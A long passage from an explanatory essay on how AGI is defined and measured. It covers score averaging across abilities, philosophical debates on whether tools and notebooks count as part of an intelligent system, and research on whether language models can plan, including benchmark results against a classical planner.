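In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores for only these two models, so the 57% is for a system that OpenAI has since superseded. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. That makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

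Planning is worth one point out of 100. It is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 gets the full point. The sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip with 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, using only the direct flights that exist and meeting a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. (The stays add up to 16 days because each travel day counts for both cities. Reykjavik, London, Bucharest is the order that works.)

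All the information is in the question, and nothing changes while the system is working. Someone organising a real conference also has to notice if the hall becomes unavailable and try something else. The closest ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list is *adaptation*, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. It is worth one more point, and GPT-5 scored zero for it. So a system could be useless at the kind of planning the tool-dependent definition requires and lose only a point or two. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't trying to predict which jobs AI will automate, but very little of their score concerns planning, which matters when people quote it as a measure of what agents can do.

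Long-term memory storage, by contrast, is worth ten points: four for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the substance of a story or an event, and three for exact recall. The memory test with the 20 speakers would fall mostly under linking, and without the notebook the model gets no points.

With the notebook, the model probably still gets no points. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss two common ways of making up for poor memory. One is to keep everything in a very long context window, which uses working memory in place of storage. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails once a task has built up days or weeks of material. The other is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the prompt. They think this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably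 recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experience. They call both workarounds *capability contortions*, which can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". A notebook that the model searches on Tuesday looks like the same kind of contortion. The model's skill at reading the notes would earn points under reading and writing instead.

They would accept some additions. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters. Sun and colleagues also count this kind of add-on as part of the model. But if the adapter stored the speakers' diets and also produced 19 correct answers, a tester who saw only the answers couldn't tell it from the notebook. The objections about resource use and overload don't distinguish them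 either, because 20 short entries take little storage and are easy to read. Distinguishing them here requires a view about what belongs to a mind, which a score can't provide.

### A list that includes the tools

Google DeepMind researchers have since published their own list of ten abilities, and they take nearly the opposite view of tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning. The other two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties. Legg, who helped devise universal intelligence, is a co-author.

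They would test each system on a large set of unpublished tasks and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. They haven't published profiles of any real systems, and they say that good tests don't yet exist for attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition.

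Scoring above the human median in all ten faculties is a harder standard than Burnell and colleagues make it sound. They say that a system that did so would match at least half of the people in the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it reaches half only if the same people are in the top half for every faculty.

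They favour testing the whole system, "including any built-in tools or modules". Companies often don't reveal how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone wouldn't show how the product behaves in use. They also list tool use as a separate ability, under generation. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then becomes more intelligent when someone builds a better harness for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

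Tools also make the individual tests harder to interpret. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. They let the designers of each test decide whether to allow tools, but require at least that people get the same tools as the AI. For the 20 speakers, that means giving the people paper. The model's score of 19 would then be below the median, and the test would mostly measure careful copying.

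Burnell and colleagues offer an intrinsic list of abilities but apply it to agent systems. This is a reasonable compromise for comparing products, though it is a poor way to find out whether a model can remember anything unless the tester also runs the system without its notebook and reports both results.

### Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

An average can conceal a complete failure. GPT-5 gets 57% from Hendrycks and colleagues with no long-term storage at all, and a system with the same gap could in principle get 90%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this treats abilities as interchangeable, when weak memory can limit reasoning and learning as well. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

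*AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p),*

where each s is the score for one ability, as a percentage, and n is the number of abilities. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p punish uneven scores more. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, which takes the place of the formula at p = 0, is 30, and the harmonic mean, at p = −1, is 18. Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a single figure.

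Brett Reynolds, in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects instead to the equal weights. A slow system can still learn, but a system that stores nothing can't build on its experience, so the two failures shouldn't lower the score equally. He proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and partly on which abilities the others depend on. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

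The table applies these weights to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores and adds Fourati's results.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ordinary average | 27% | 57% |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% |
| Fourati, p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Fourati, p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| Fourati, p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati, averaged over p | 7% | 24% |

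Reynolds's weights worsen the problem he complains about. They raise GPT-5's score by seven points because they increase the share for the academic abilities at which it is strong and reduce the share for memory storage from 10% to 7%. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional, and different ones might do better. But in any weighted average, a system with no memory loses only the points assigned to memory.

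Fourati's method does penalize the gap, but his figures for GPT-5 depend partly on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16% depends on the size of that number, and making it a thousand times smaller would halve the result. The choice also affects the overall figure of 24%. He supports that figure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved need not match a percentage of human abilities.

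*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule, which scores each family of abilities by its worst result. If the memory family includes the speakers test both with and without the notebook, the system's memory score is zero. But adding another test can only lower the score, so the choice of tests would matter even more than it does now.

Reynolds also objects that a single sitting can't distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. He imagines a system that scores 70% on reasoning one day and 30% the next, once it has lost its earlier context. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing whether the system remembers things it learned the day before or the previous weekend. Reynolds would go further and repeat the whole battery after a delay or with the tools removed. One of his measures compares the pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after.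 It is designed to ignore the overall level, so a system whose ten scores all halved when it lost its tools would get a perfect result. The measure would need to be reported alongside the scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism. They say that equal weights are one reasonable choice among many, that the total "could be misleading", and that a system with 90% overall and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile with the total. A stronger defence, which they don't spell out, follows from their reserving the term AGI for a score of 100%. Under every average in the table, a system scores 100% if it gets full marks in every ability and less otherwise. The objections therefore apply to using the total as a measure of progress, but not to the definition of AGI.

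How much the choice of average matters depends on whether tools are allowed. Fourati shows that raising GPT-5's storage score from 0% to 30% would greatly raise its score on his measure. If Hendrycks and colleagues allowed the notebook, and it earned GPT-5 95% of the storage points, the model's ordinary average would rise from 57% to about 67%. Its geometric mean, currently zero without Fourati's adjustment, would rise to about 61%, and its harmonic mean would be about 55%. The three averages would then be within 12 points of one another.

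## Where does an intelligent system end and its tools begin?

Whether a notebook is part of an AI system or just something the system uses depends on what we count as part of a thinker. Philosophers worked on this question long before language models could store files. Some began by asking what it means to have an ability, and others by asking where a mind ends.

### A pianist without a piano

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes between *general* and *specific* abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court without a racquet still has the general ability to play tennis. She lacks the specific ability, which requires everything she needs to be in place.

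A supporter of the tool-dependent definition can say that a model without tools is like the pianist on the plane. Suitable tools and environments only let it use an ability it already has. This seems right for some tools. However well a model plans, it can't find out when a hall is free without access to the hall's calendar, and the calendar doesn't do any planning.

Other tools do more of the task themselves. Suppose someone who has never had a piano lesson sits down at a player piano, which reads notes from a paper roll and works its own keys. She pulls a lever and the piano plays a sonata. According to a well-known theory, the *conditional analysis*, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The novice would produce a sonata if she tried, so the theory implies that she has the ability to produce one. But she can't play the piano, and she couldn't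 produce the sonata if the roll tore.

Two more distinctions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe the novice's situation better. Kadri Vihvelin separates *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a person's internal make-up, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. The novice has only a wide ability to produce sonatas. Two copies of one model have the same narrow abilities even if only one copy has a browser. Simon Kittle separates *global* abilities, which a person can use in many kinds of circumstances, from *local* ones, such as a serve that works only in still air on a good court. A model that plans well in only one harness has a very local ability, but it would still meet the tool-dependent definition.

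These terms don't show whether a particular tool supplies an opportunity or part of the ability. A rough test is to change the user. A novice sounds worse than a pianist on an ordinary piano, but not on a player piano. Cheng and colleagues' virtual computer was like an ordinary piano, since it mostly helped the stronger models and mostly hurt the weakest. The harnesses that other AI systems built for GPT-5.4-mini were closer to player pianos, because they already contained much of the reasoning.

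The test is only rough, because a tool can remove one difference between its users and leave another. People with calculators are equally good at long division, but some are still better than others at knowing which numbers to divide.

### What a system knows and what it does

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between *competence*, the knowledge a speaker has, and *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) applies it to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know all the grammar but run out of working memory.

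Psychologists have learned to remove such constraints before deciding what a creature knows. Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. When researchers showed them puppet shows, which require no control of the hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, apparently because they expected them to fall. Other researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language, since a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be wrong for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

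Nim's case is a good model for deciding when a tool is fair. Sign language gave him another way to express what he knew without composing his sentences for him. Similarly, a file store can give a model room to write out a plan that is too long for a single reply. But if the files already include a finished timetable, the help is more like having a human companion complete Nim's sentences.

Firestone recommends making a comparison fair by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or adapting the task to each. In the test with the 20 speakers' diets, a tester could take the notebook away from everyone, but couldn't make human volunteers forget all of Monday. People have limits too, and few human organisers could keep a conference budget in their heads. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias that Buckner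 described in 2013, in which researchers compare other creatures or machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

The distinction has limits here. Firestone asks whether machines process things as people do, and treats whether they are truly intelligent as a separate question. A limitation can also constrain performance in one ability but be a missing part of another. For example, a poor memory doesn't count against someone's grammar, but an organiser who forgets every booking overnight seems to lack something that planning requires, at least until they start carrying a notebook.

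### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the image just as quickly, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

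The general rule, which philosophers call the *parity principle*, is that something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does a job we would readily count as thinking had it happened inside the head.

The more famous example is about belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has "51st Street" in his notebook, and so has a different belief.

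Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource must generally be available when the person needs it, but not always. To the objection that the real mind is whatever we can take anywhere, and a notebook is easy to lose, they reply that brains also stop working properly in sleep or after too much drink. They give four features that make Otto's case a clear one: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it at some time in the past. A guidebook he consulted once wouldn't qualify. They doubt that the last feature, past acceptance, is necessary.

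The table applies these conditions to three tools that an AI agent might have for the conference.

| Condition | The model's own notes on diets | A code interpreter | A timetable planner that an engineer wrote for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used whenever relevant | Yes, if the harness opens the file in every session | If the model remembers to use it | For this timetable only |
| Easy to reach | Yes | Yes | Yes, while connected |
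| Trusted automatically | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the model can't check the result |
| Accepted earlier | Yes, when the model wrote the notes | Only for programs the model wrote or checked | No |

The notes have the strongest claim to be part of the system. If Otto's notebook counts as his memory, it is hard to see why the model's notes file is only a trick for hiding its lack of memory, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues treat similar aids. The condition about trust is awkward, though, because a model that checks each entry for copying mistakes trusts its notes less. They therefore count less clearly as its memory, even though checking makes it a better organiser.

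A code interpreter is more like the Tetris button than the notebook, because it carries out a process rather than storing beliefs. In work by Cheng and colleagues, a model wrote a program that searched for sentences by going through combinations of words. If the model had gone through those combinations internally, people who credit models with reasoning would have called that reasoning, so by parity the program's search counts as reasoning too.

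Unfortunately, the same argument applies to the engineer's planner. If the model's parameters contained a procedure for timetabling 40 talks, it would be part of the model's thinking, so an identical procedure in a separate program should count too. Clark and Chalmers could exclude the planner as a one-off, like the guidebook, but not if the engineer leaves it connected and the model always uses it. Requiring past acceptance might still exclude it, but they doubt that condition. Dropping the condition could also make far too much count as part of the mind, a problem that critics call *cognitive bloat*. Clark and Chalmers expect that the internet isn't part of most people's minds, because people don't rely on it or trust it enough. But an agent that always has a search engine and always believes the top result comes close to meeting both conditions.

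Under the extended mind thesis, the planner can count as part of the agent system, but that doesn't show who should get credit for the timetable. Including the planner also doesn't make the system more general, since the planner only makes timetables.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reject the idea. They accuse extended-mind theorists of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is concluding that a thing is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. They illustrate the fallacy with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Nerves interact closely with the muscles they control, but they aren't part of those muscles.

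Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process thinking. They propose that thinking requires *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on people's conventions. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should. They argue that a thought about a tree gets its meaning from some natural relation to trees. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as the stop sign does, so the notebook isn't part of his thinking. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what thinking is.

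They add that the brain processes information differently from familiar tools. As evidence, they say that it can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, whereas devices such as phones and personal computers can't. Ordinary phones now do both, so this evidence no longer supports the claim. They could still argue that phones do these things differently from the brain, but they would need to explain why the difference matters.

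Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that much of the dispute is miscommunication. In a passage quoted on Aizawa's blog, The Bounds of Cognition (2010), Clark says that it hardly makes sense to ask whether a pencil or a neuron is itself "cognitive". No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. This answers the joke but not the demand for a theory, because some wholes think and others don't. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they add that the whole system must take responsibility for what its representations mean. An agent that treats a wrong note as its own mistake and corrects it might meet that condition better than one that trusts every entry.

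Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a more modest alternative, the *embedded* view, on which thinking can depend very heavily on things outside the thinker without those things becoming part of it. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. You can just look for whatever is moving, without comparing faces with a detailed picture in memory. The arrangement of the room saves you mental work, but it isn't part of your mind. Rupert also points out that understanding one thing may require understanding another that isn't part of it. Historians of the German invasion of Poland need to know about Germany's economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

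If both views explain the same facts, Rupert prefers the embedded one because it changes less of what we already believe. Clark and Chalmers think their view gives simpler explanations because we can say Otto went to 53rd Street because he believed the museum was there, without mentioning the notebook every time. That may be simpler while everything works. But when an agent serves nuts to a guest with an allergy, its makers need to know whether the model misread the notes or someone altered the file, so a description that keeps the model and its notes separate is more useful.

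The embedded view is compatible with much of the tool-dependent definition of AGI. A model can still get credit for finding, choosing and using tools well, but the tools are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa's view might give Hendrycks and colleagues a reason to accept a trained memory adapter but not a notebook. If a model's internal states have non-derived content, an adapter that changes those states could plausibly have such content too, while a file of English sentences couldn't. But whether those states have such content is disputed, and if they don't, neither the model nor the notebook thinks by this standard.

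### A machine that only looks things up

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person in separate rooms and has to tell which is which. The test ignores what is inside the machine, and MIT's *Minds and Machines* (2015) presents it as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass the test without having any intelligence.

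The machine's programmers first write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed, with good replies on the machine's side. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and prints the next line. It repeats this after each message, matching the whole conversation so far, and does nothing except look things up. Block concludes that any intelligence in the answers belongs to the programmers. He also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a view he calls *psychologism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present the machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, as a decisive objection to Turing's test.

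Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Others object that nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 strings of 20 words. Even if only one in a billion made sense, the table would need 10^51 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block needs the machine only to be possible in principle, because he is asking what intelligence is.

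A real system small enough to fit in a data centre can't have stored an answer to everything, so if it keeps succeeding at varied tasks that nobody prepared it for, it must be doing something other than looking up whole answers. But if the builder has seen a test of 500 questions, they can easily store all the answers in a lookup table. Success on new tasks is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is doing more than looking up answers.

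A commenter quoted by Leiter Reports (2026) used the lookup table to challenge Chen and colleagues' claim that human-level AI already exists. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can, and a big enough table could in principle do those. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they defend their method by arguing that we judge other people by their behaviour and conversation without looking inside their heads. This is a good reason to treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection to the definition.

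### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is an objection even to systems that do much more than look things up. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese is shut in a room with a huge book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out excellent answers in Chinese, without understanding a word of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

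The *systems reply* is that the man is only one component, and that the whole room, including its rules and paper, understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand a sentence that no single neuron understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do the work in his head, outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, because his head might now hold two systems of thought, one that knows Chinese and one that doesn't.

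The systems reply resembles the step from judging a model to judging an agent system, with the man as the model and the rulebook as its tools. But even if the whole room understands Chinese, the man contributes very little, because nearly everything particular to Chinese is in the rulebook. With a Korean rulebook, he would answer in Korean, and without a rulebook he could not use either language in another job. The systems reply may therefore be right that the whole system understands, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know what the model can do with other tools.

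Searle's argument doesn't support intrinsic definitions either. If he is right, moving the whole rulebook into the model wouldn't produce understanding, so a perfect score without tools would be no better proof of understanding than a perfect score with them. He objects to treating any result as proof of understanding, but a model could still be very good at organising conferences without it.

### Is it only a simulation?

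Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes several of these objections to Chen and colleagues. He says their definition is circular, because it explains intelligence by "cognitive tasks" and people often use "cognitive" for whatever requires intelligence. He also says it is too broad, because a definition based on tasks fails to separate intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite.

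He adds that doing mathematics or science follows from intelligence but isn't its essence, partly because immaturity or brain damage can prevent people from doing mathematics. He thinks the essence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another. A reader pointed out in the comments that immaturity and brain damage can also prevent people from reasoning logically, so this argument doesn't distinguish the essence of intelligence from its effects.

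Feser's main argument is that we already know AI only simulates intelligence. He compares it to stage magic, which isn't real magic however impressive the tricks become, because the methods are ordinary. He says computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better programs only produce better imitations. He takes the terms *syntax* (form) and *semantics* (meaning) from Searle.

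The objection about definitions is stronger than the one about magic. We can rule out magic in a card trick because real magic would, by definition, need something beyond ordinary causes. But his opponents dispute that intelligence needs anything beyond the right kind of physical process. The analogy doesn't settle that dispute, though he refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for the fuller case. Another reader asked him whether there is any specific thing that computers will never do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, someone could accept his whole argument and still expect agents to do most people's jobs, as long as they didn't call it intelligence.

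In an earlier passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019), Feser says the intelligence is all in a computer's designers and users. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, makes a similar complaint about Grady and Huang's definition of AGI as the ability to figure things out. His example is a line fitted to data, which gives a prediction for a value nobody has tried before. Briggs says the people who wrote the code did the real figuring. In his opinion, adding programs that collect more data and fit more lines doesn't change this, because they still follow a script.

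That is convincing for the fitted line and for Block's machine, but much less so for a system whose makers don't know the answer. The programmers of Deep Blue couldn't have beaten the world chess champion themselves, so they can't have supplied each winning move. Briggs replies to such cases that unpredictable output only shows the limits of the programmers' intelligence. But the programmers worked out how to build something that would find the moves, and it is odd to say that they did the figuring if they couldn't have found the moves themselves.

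### Where did the solution come from?

Briggs asks a useful question but answers it too quickly. These arguments best support a criterion based on where the task-specific parts of a solution came from. When an agent succeeds, we can ask which parts of the solution were specific to the task, and whether the agent worked them out after receiving the task or someone else supplied them in advance.

The notes on the speakers' diets are specific to the task, but the model gets the credit because it wrote them. It would get much less if a developer had typed them in. A code interpreter contains nothing about conferences, so a timetabling program that the model writes there is the model's work, but the engineer's planner is not. The criterion can also divide the credit, as in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry example, where other people wrote the conversion software but the model worked out that it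 needed it.

This criterion is useful because people can apply it without settling where minds end. Clark and Chalmers disagree with Rupert about whether a planner could be part of the thinker, but all three could agree about who wrote it. The criterion also explains what is wrong with Block's machine and the player piano. Chollet's penalty for built-in knowledge reflects much the same idea.

It has serious weaknesses, though. A human organiser also learned from teachers, colleagues and books. If a company trains a model on thousands of conference timetables, it's unclear whether the resulting skill belongs to the model or the company. We usually give people credit for what they learned, provided they can adapt it to new cases. But then the credit depends largely on how well a skill transfers, rather than on where it came from.

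The line between general and task-specific tools is also blurred. A program that solves any problem stated as a list of constraints can schedule talks, plan dinner seating and solve sudoku puzzles. It can be impossible to trace where a solution came from, because companies often keep their training data secret and a model with internet access may find the entire answer already published.

Duplicates pose a harder problem. Two agent systems could be identical in every part, including a file that contains a timetable planner, even though the model wrote the planner in one system and an engineer wrote it and copied it into the other. Both would then do exactly the same things in the same circumstances, so it seems they must have the same abilities, yet the criterion credits only one of them with the planner.

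The best answer is to treat a tool's origin as evidence about intelligence rather than part of its definition. The model that wrote the planner on Monday showed that it could write one. The other system contains the same model, so it could have written one too, but its perfect timetable is no evidence of that because an engineer wrote its planner. To find out, someone would have to delete the engineer's planner and ask for another timetable.

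## Can language models plan without outside help?

Researchers in automated planning use a stricter version of the test in which the timetable program was deleted. They describe a problem completely, ask a model for a plan without tools, and use a program to check every step. Sometimes they also disguise the problem so that the model can't simply adapt a plan it has read.

### A problem with three blocks

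Most of these tests use *classical planning* problems, in which one agent acts, the result of every action is certain, and nothing is hidden. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A problem consists of an initial state, the available actions, and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

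Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true, and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The agent can take the action in state s only if s contains everything in pre(a). The new state is then:

*s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).*

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is *valid* if the agent can take each action in the state that the earlier ones produced, and the final state satisfies the whole goal.

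The standard example is Blocksworld. In a simple version, the only action is to move one block onto the table or onto another block. Both the block being moved and any block it lands on must have nothing on top of them. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C to the table | Move B onto C |
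| 2 | Move B onto C | Move A onto B (impossible, because C is on A) |
| 3 | Move A onto B | |

The invalid plan consists of the two moves that seem to follow from the goal. An equally natural plan is to move C to the table and then put A on B. Both moves are legal, but B can't then go onto C because A is on top of it. The planner has to look ahead because achieving one half of the goal can block the other. Planning a conference poses the same problem when booking the best hall leaves too little money for catering.

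Researchers write these problems in a formal language, PDDL, so that a program such as VAL can check any proposed plan. They also have *classical planners*, programs that search possible states for a route to the goal.

### Planning or remembering?

Early claims that language models could plan often relied on everyday tasks. A model that produces a good plan for a birthday party may have worked it out or read hundreds of similar plans. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) made this objection and proposed a set of tests based on the International Planning Competition, where classical planners compete. The models of the time did poorly on many of the tests, including the basic one of writing a valid plan.

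Blocksworld is famous enough that it may also appear in models' training data. Valmeekam and his collaborators therefore created disguised versions, which keep the rules of a problem but change its names. In one version, random strings of characters replace words such as "move", "block" and "table". A classical planner does equally well on the original and disguised versions because it doesn't use the words' meanings. If a language model does worse on the disguised version, it was getting some help from those meanings.

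Using that help can be legitimate. People would also find a puzzle about stacking blocks easier than the same puzzle about meaningless strings, and a conference organiser is expected to know what a hall is. The disguised version tests the narrower ability to plan from the stated rules alone.

Valmeekam's group later tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing a significant improvement over earlier models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same line of research as showing that even reasoning models can't plan reliably. Both can be right, since a model can improve a great deal and still be unreliable.

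### Letting a checker reject bad plans

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded from the early failures that language models can't plan by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a harness that combines a model with external checkers.

Suppose the harness gives the model the three-block problem, and the model proposes the invalid plan from the table. A checker runs through the plan and reports that step 2 is impossible because C is on top of A. The harness adds this criticism to the prompt and prompts the model again. The model then proposes moving C first, the checker finds no fault, and the harness returns the plan. If every proposal fails, the harness eventually stops.

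The checkers must be *sound*, meaning they never approve an invalid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues don't trust the model to check its own plans, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct their own plans. A sound checker guarantees that any plan the harness returns is valid, but not that the harness will return one. The guarantee covers only what the formal description includes. For example, if the description omits that the conference hall closes at six, the checker will approve a dinner there at eight.

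A checker can raise the success rate a lot without changing the model. Suppose a model's plans are valid 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one valid plan in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, which reduces the gain, but useful criticism can increase it.

The loop, rather than the model, may therefore be doing the planning. A program that ignores the goal and makes three random legal moves would have three options at the start, six once C is on the table, and three once B is on C, so it would produce the valid plan once in 54 attempts on average. With a checker and 200 attempts, it would succeed about 98% of the time without doing any planning. But if the shortest plan needed 20 moves, with three options at each, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences to try. A model that finds such a plan within ten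 attempts has done nearly all of the planning itself, because the checker has only rejected its failures. The number of attempts is therefore a better guide to the model's contribution than the final success rate.

How much a checker contributes also depends on the kind of criticism it gives. A checker that answers only "valid" or "invalid" adds very little to the plan. One that names the faulty step does some of the diagnosis, and one that suggests a better action does some of the planning. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a complaint that people sometimes do this last part without noticing, because they keep prompting until they see a plan they like and so resolve the conflicts between its parts themselves.

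Outside help can also come from another model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system in which specialised agents repair planning code. For example, one agent fixes the syntax and another refines the plan. The system brings weaker models close to the accuracy of frontier models, the most capable available. But a frontier model decides at every step which agent to call, so the result doesn't show that the weaker models can plan nearly as well on their own.

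### Frontier models against a classical planner

The title "LLMs Can't Plan" is now outdated. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three models with LAMA, a strong classical planner. It took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 360 new tasks, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per task, with no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans but gave the models no feedback. The prompt did include a list of common mistakes and two worked examples from other kinds of problem. LAMA got 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

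The third model, DeepSeek R1, solved 157 standard tasks and 93 disguised ones. The table shows how many tasks the others solved, out of 45 of each kind.

| Problem | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
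| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| **Total** | **204** | **205** | **152** | **155** | **146** |

GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall because its lead on two kinds of problem, Childsnack and Spanner, offset its deficit on the other six. GPT-5 solved 83 tasks to LAMA's 33 on those two, and 122 to LAMA's 171 on the rest. Spanner seems to have a simple recipe, which is to collect every spanner on the way to the gate where the nuts are. A model may be able to infer this from the description, whereas a planner has to find it by searching. Recognizing a recipe is a planning skill, but a different one from finding a way through a crowded Sokoban grid.

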